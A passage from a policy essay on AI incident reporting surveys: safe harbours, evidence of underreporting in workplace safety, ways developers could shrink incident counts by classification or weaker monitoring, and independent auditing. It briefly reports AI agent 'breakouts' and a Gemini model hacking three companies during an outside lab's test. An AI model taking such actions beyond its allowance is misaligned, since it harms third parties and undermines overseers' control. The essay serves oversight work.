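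Even if the leniency also covered AI developers, a request to federal agencies wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Only legislation can keep a report out of their lawsuits. The Justice Department's AI task force will write guidance on prosecutions and on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to the law firm Bracewell. That guidance could still help developers in criminal cases by giving them credit for prompt, complete reports.

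A pilot also needs to test whether protection changes what developers report. The share of incidents found by outsiders that the developer had already reported is a better measure of this than the total number of reports, which also rises when there are more incidents. CNA observed in November that some of the year's AI breakouts became public only after independent researchers discovered them. Such cases should become rarer if a safe harbour works.

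### Competition

A low incident count is valuable to a developer. Corporate customers want to know that an agent won't damage their systems, and investors that it won't bring lawsuits. The stakes rose when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Zvi noted the offering's due date in the weekly newsletter *AI #195*.

A stock market listing also makes it legally riskier for a developer to publish false figures. US law lets investors sue over a seriously misleading statement in the documents for a share offering. Once a company is public, it must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is important to investors. These rules discourage outright lies, but they leave companies plenty of room to decide what to count.

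Researchers in other industries have measured underreporting by comparing employers' figures with records that the employers don't control. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues, 2006) matched Michigan employers' injury reports for 1999 to 2001 with workers' compensation claims and other records. The national survey, which relies on employers' reports, had missed 61% of the cases, or 68% after a statistical correction for cases missing from every source. Other researchers dispute the size of the gap because the sources don't cover exactly the same cases.

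*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst et al., 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors on a large construction site with medical claims. Companies whose workers described a poor attitude to safety had left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in the logs, compared with 47% at companies with a good attitude. At those rates, a company with a poor attitude and 100 injuries would report 19, while one with a good attitude and 50 injuries would report about 26, so a customer who chose the contractor with the lower number would pick the one with more injuries.

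A company can sometimes make its injury log look better without falsifying it. In the United States, an injury generally goes into the log if it needs more than first aid, so a doctor who uses a bandage instead of stitches can keep it out. For a 2009 report, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed doctors and nurses who treat workplace injuries. More than a third said employers or workers had pressed them to give too little treatment to hide an injury or make it look minor.

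### Bonuses tied to counts

The evidence is mixed on whether bonuses for low injury counts make underreporting worse, as many people expect. In 2012 the GAO estimated that a quarter of American manufacturers had safety incentive programmes. It found only two studies of whether such programmes affect reporting, and neither found a relationship, though several experts believed there was one.

Hester Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters at three union training centres. Fewer than half said their workplace reported injuries all or most of the time. Reporting was 50% less common where workers faced discipline for getting hurt, but it had little direct association with rewards for good safety figures. The survey relies on what apprentices remembered and believed, but it suggests that punishing workers for injuries discourages reporting more than rewarding good safety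 figures does.

Contracts can also create pressure not to report incidents. In 2011 Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board reviewed the records of Network Rail, which runs the country's railway tracks, and estimated that 500 to 600 injuries that kept people off work had gone unreported over five years. It linked the underreporting to performance targets and contractors' fear of losing business. The board noticed the problem partly because the number of minor injuries looked too low compared with major ones, which are harder to hide.

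An AI survey could use the same test. If a developer reports several serious break-ins but hardly any precursor events, it is probably failing to detect precursors or leaving them out. The expected ratio of precursors to serious incidents has to come from several years of industry-wide data, because a single developer has too few serious incidents to estimate it.

The findings also suggest that developers shouldn't tie bonuses to the number of incidents, especially for the managers who decide what counts as one. Developers could instead reward teams for finding seeded events, finishing repairs on time and reporting near misses, although people can game these measures too. For example, if a team got a bonus for each near miss, it would soon report many trivial ones.

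### Five ways to lower a count without becoming safer

| Route | How it could look at an AI developer | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow classification | Staff decide that an agent's action was "instructed" or not significant | An auditor reviews a random sample of rejected cases |
| Weaker monitoring | The developer searches fewer logs or raises the threshold for an alert | Seeded events, and the share of activity that nobody searched |
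| Late detection | Alerts stay unread until after the reporting deadline | An auditor compares the dates of alerts with the dates of decisions |
| Moving work to contractors | An outside laboratory runs the riskiest tests | Both companies report the event, and the collector removes duplicates |
| Not joining | The developer sends no return | The collector publishes a list of participants, and researchers track outside reports |

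**Narrow classification** is probably the easiest way to leave incidents out, because it can be legal and even sincere. The federal definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by an attacker and, according to National Law Review, actions by a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. A developer can therefore leave a case out of its main count by blaming an agent's behaviour on a suspicious web page. Researchers draw similar boundaries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers only safety and rights incidents and excludes cases in which outsiders compromise a system, though it acknowledges that the two can be related.

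An auditor can find wrongly dismissed cases by reviewing a sample of the cases a developer dismissed, but a small sample may not be enough. Suppose a developer's monitoring flags 10,000 actions in a year, and staff dismiss all but 10. If they wrongly dismissed 200, a random sample of 200 dismissed cases has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If they wrongly dismissed only 10, the same sample has an 18% chance of including one, even though the true number of incidents is twice the reported number. The auditor would need to read about 2,600 cases for a 95% chance. It would be more efficient to sort the dismissed cases by how serious they look and read most of those near the top.

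If a developer weakens its monitoring, there are no rejected cases to review, so an auditor should record the monitoring settings at the start of each year and ask the developer to explain any changes. A change can be innocent, because a good team will remove alerts that are nearly always false.

**Late detection** can also be deliberate or accidental. Besides checking the dates of alerts, a collector can accept updates to last year's return and publish how much each one adds to the count. If a developer's first count always doubles a year later, the developer is either searching late or reporting late.

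**Moving work to contractors** is already a realistic problem, because Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Each could hold the other responsible, Google because the laboratory was in charge and the laboratory because the model was Google's. API avoids this by making the company that runs a plant responsible for reporting and by including contractors' hours in the rate. An AI survey could ask developers for every event involving their models in work they commissioned, and include the contractor's agent activity in the exposure measure. Independent tests, such as those by the UK AI Security Institute, would stay separate.

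**Not joining** is the hardest omission to prevent in a voluntary programme. IAPS suggests that developers pay a kind of bond before joining and get it back in instalments for participating in good faith. This would discourage members from leaving or neglecting their duties, but it could also give a reluctant company another reason not to join. A public list of participants costs nothing, and large customers could ask that a supplier be on it before they sign a contract.

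### Who checks the checkers

The companies that signed the White House Accord will choose their own external auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why that could be a problem. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) changing this for about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had somebody else repeat some of the measurements.

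Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and AI incidents are harder to measure than pollution. Still, the results suggest fairly clearly that in an AI survey, the collector rather than the developer should assign the auditor, and a second auditor should repeat part of the work.

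Auditors also have to look beyond documents. In its 2009 report, the GAO criticised the US workplace safety agency because its checks of injury logs didn't always include interviews with workers. An inspector who only compares a log with a company's other records will miss an injury that nobody wrote down.

Outsiders can supply some of what the papers lack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports with an accessible channel for the public, and having an independent agency investigate significant incidents. Under the federal guidance, developers should set up channels for outsiders to report problems to them, according to National Law Review. A collector could match these reports with developers' returns. If outsiders know of 20 incidents involving a developer's agents and only 12 are in its return, the developer has reported 60%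 of the incidents visible from outside. It has probably reported a smaller share of the incidents that outsiders don't know about, because it knows that nobody else can see them.

Employees can also see what a developer leaves out. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

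California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. It may not protect an engineer who says her employer left ordinary control incidents out of a voluntary survey, since the omission might be neither illegal nor catastrophic. To fill this gap, developers could promise in writing, when they join the survey, not to punish staff who contact the collector or the auditor. The collector could also send all staff who handle incidents a short anonymous questionnaire every year, asking whether they know of an event that should have been counted. Norway gives offshore workers a similar questionnaire every two years.
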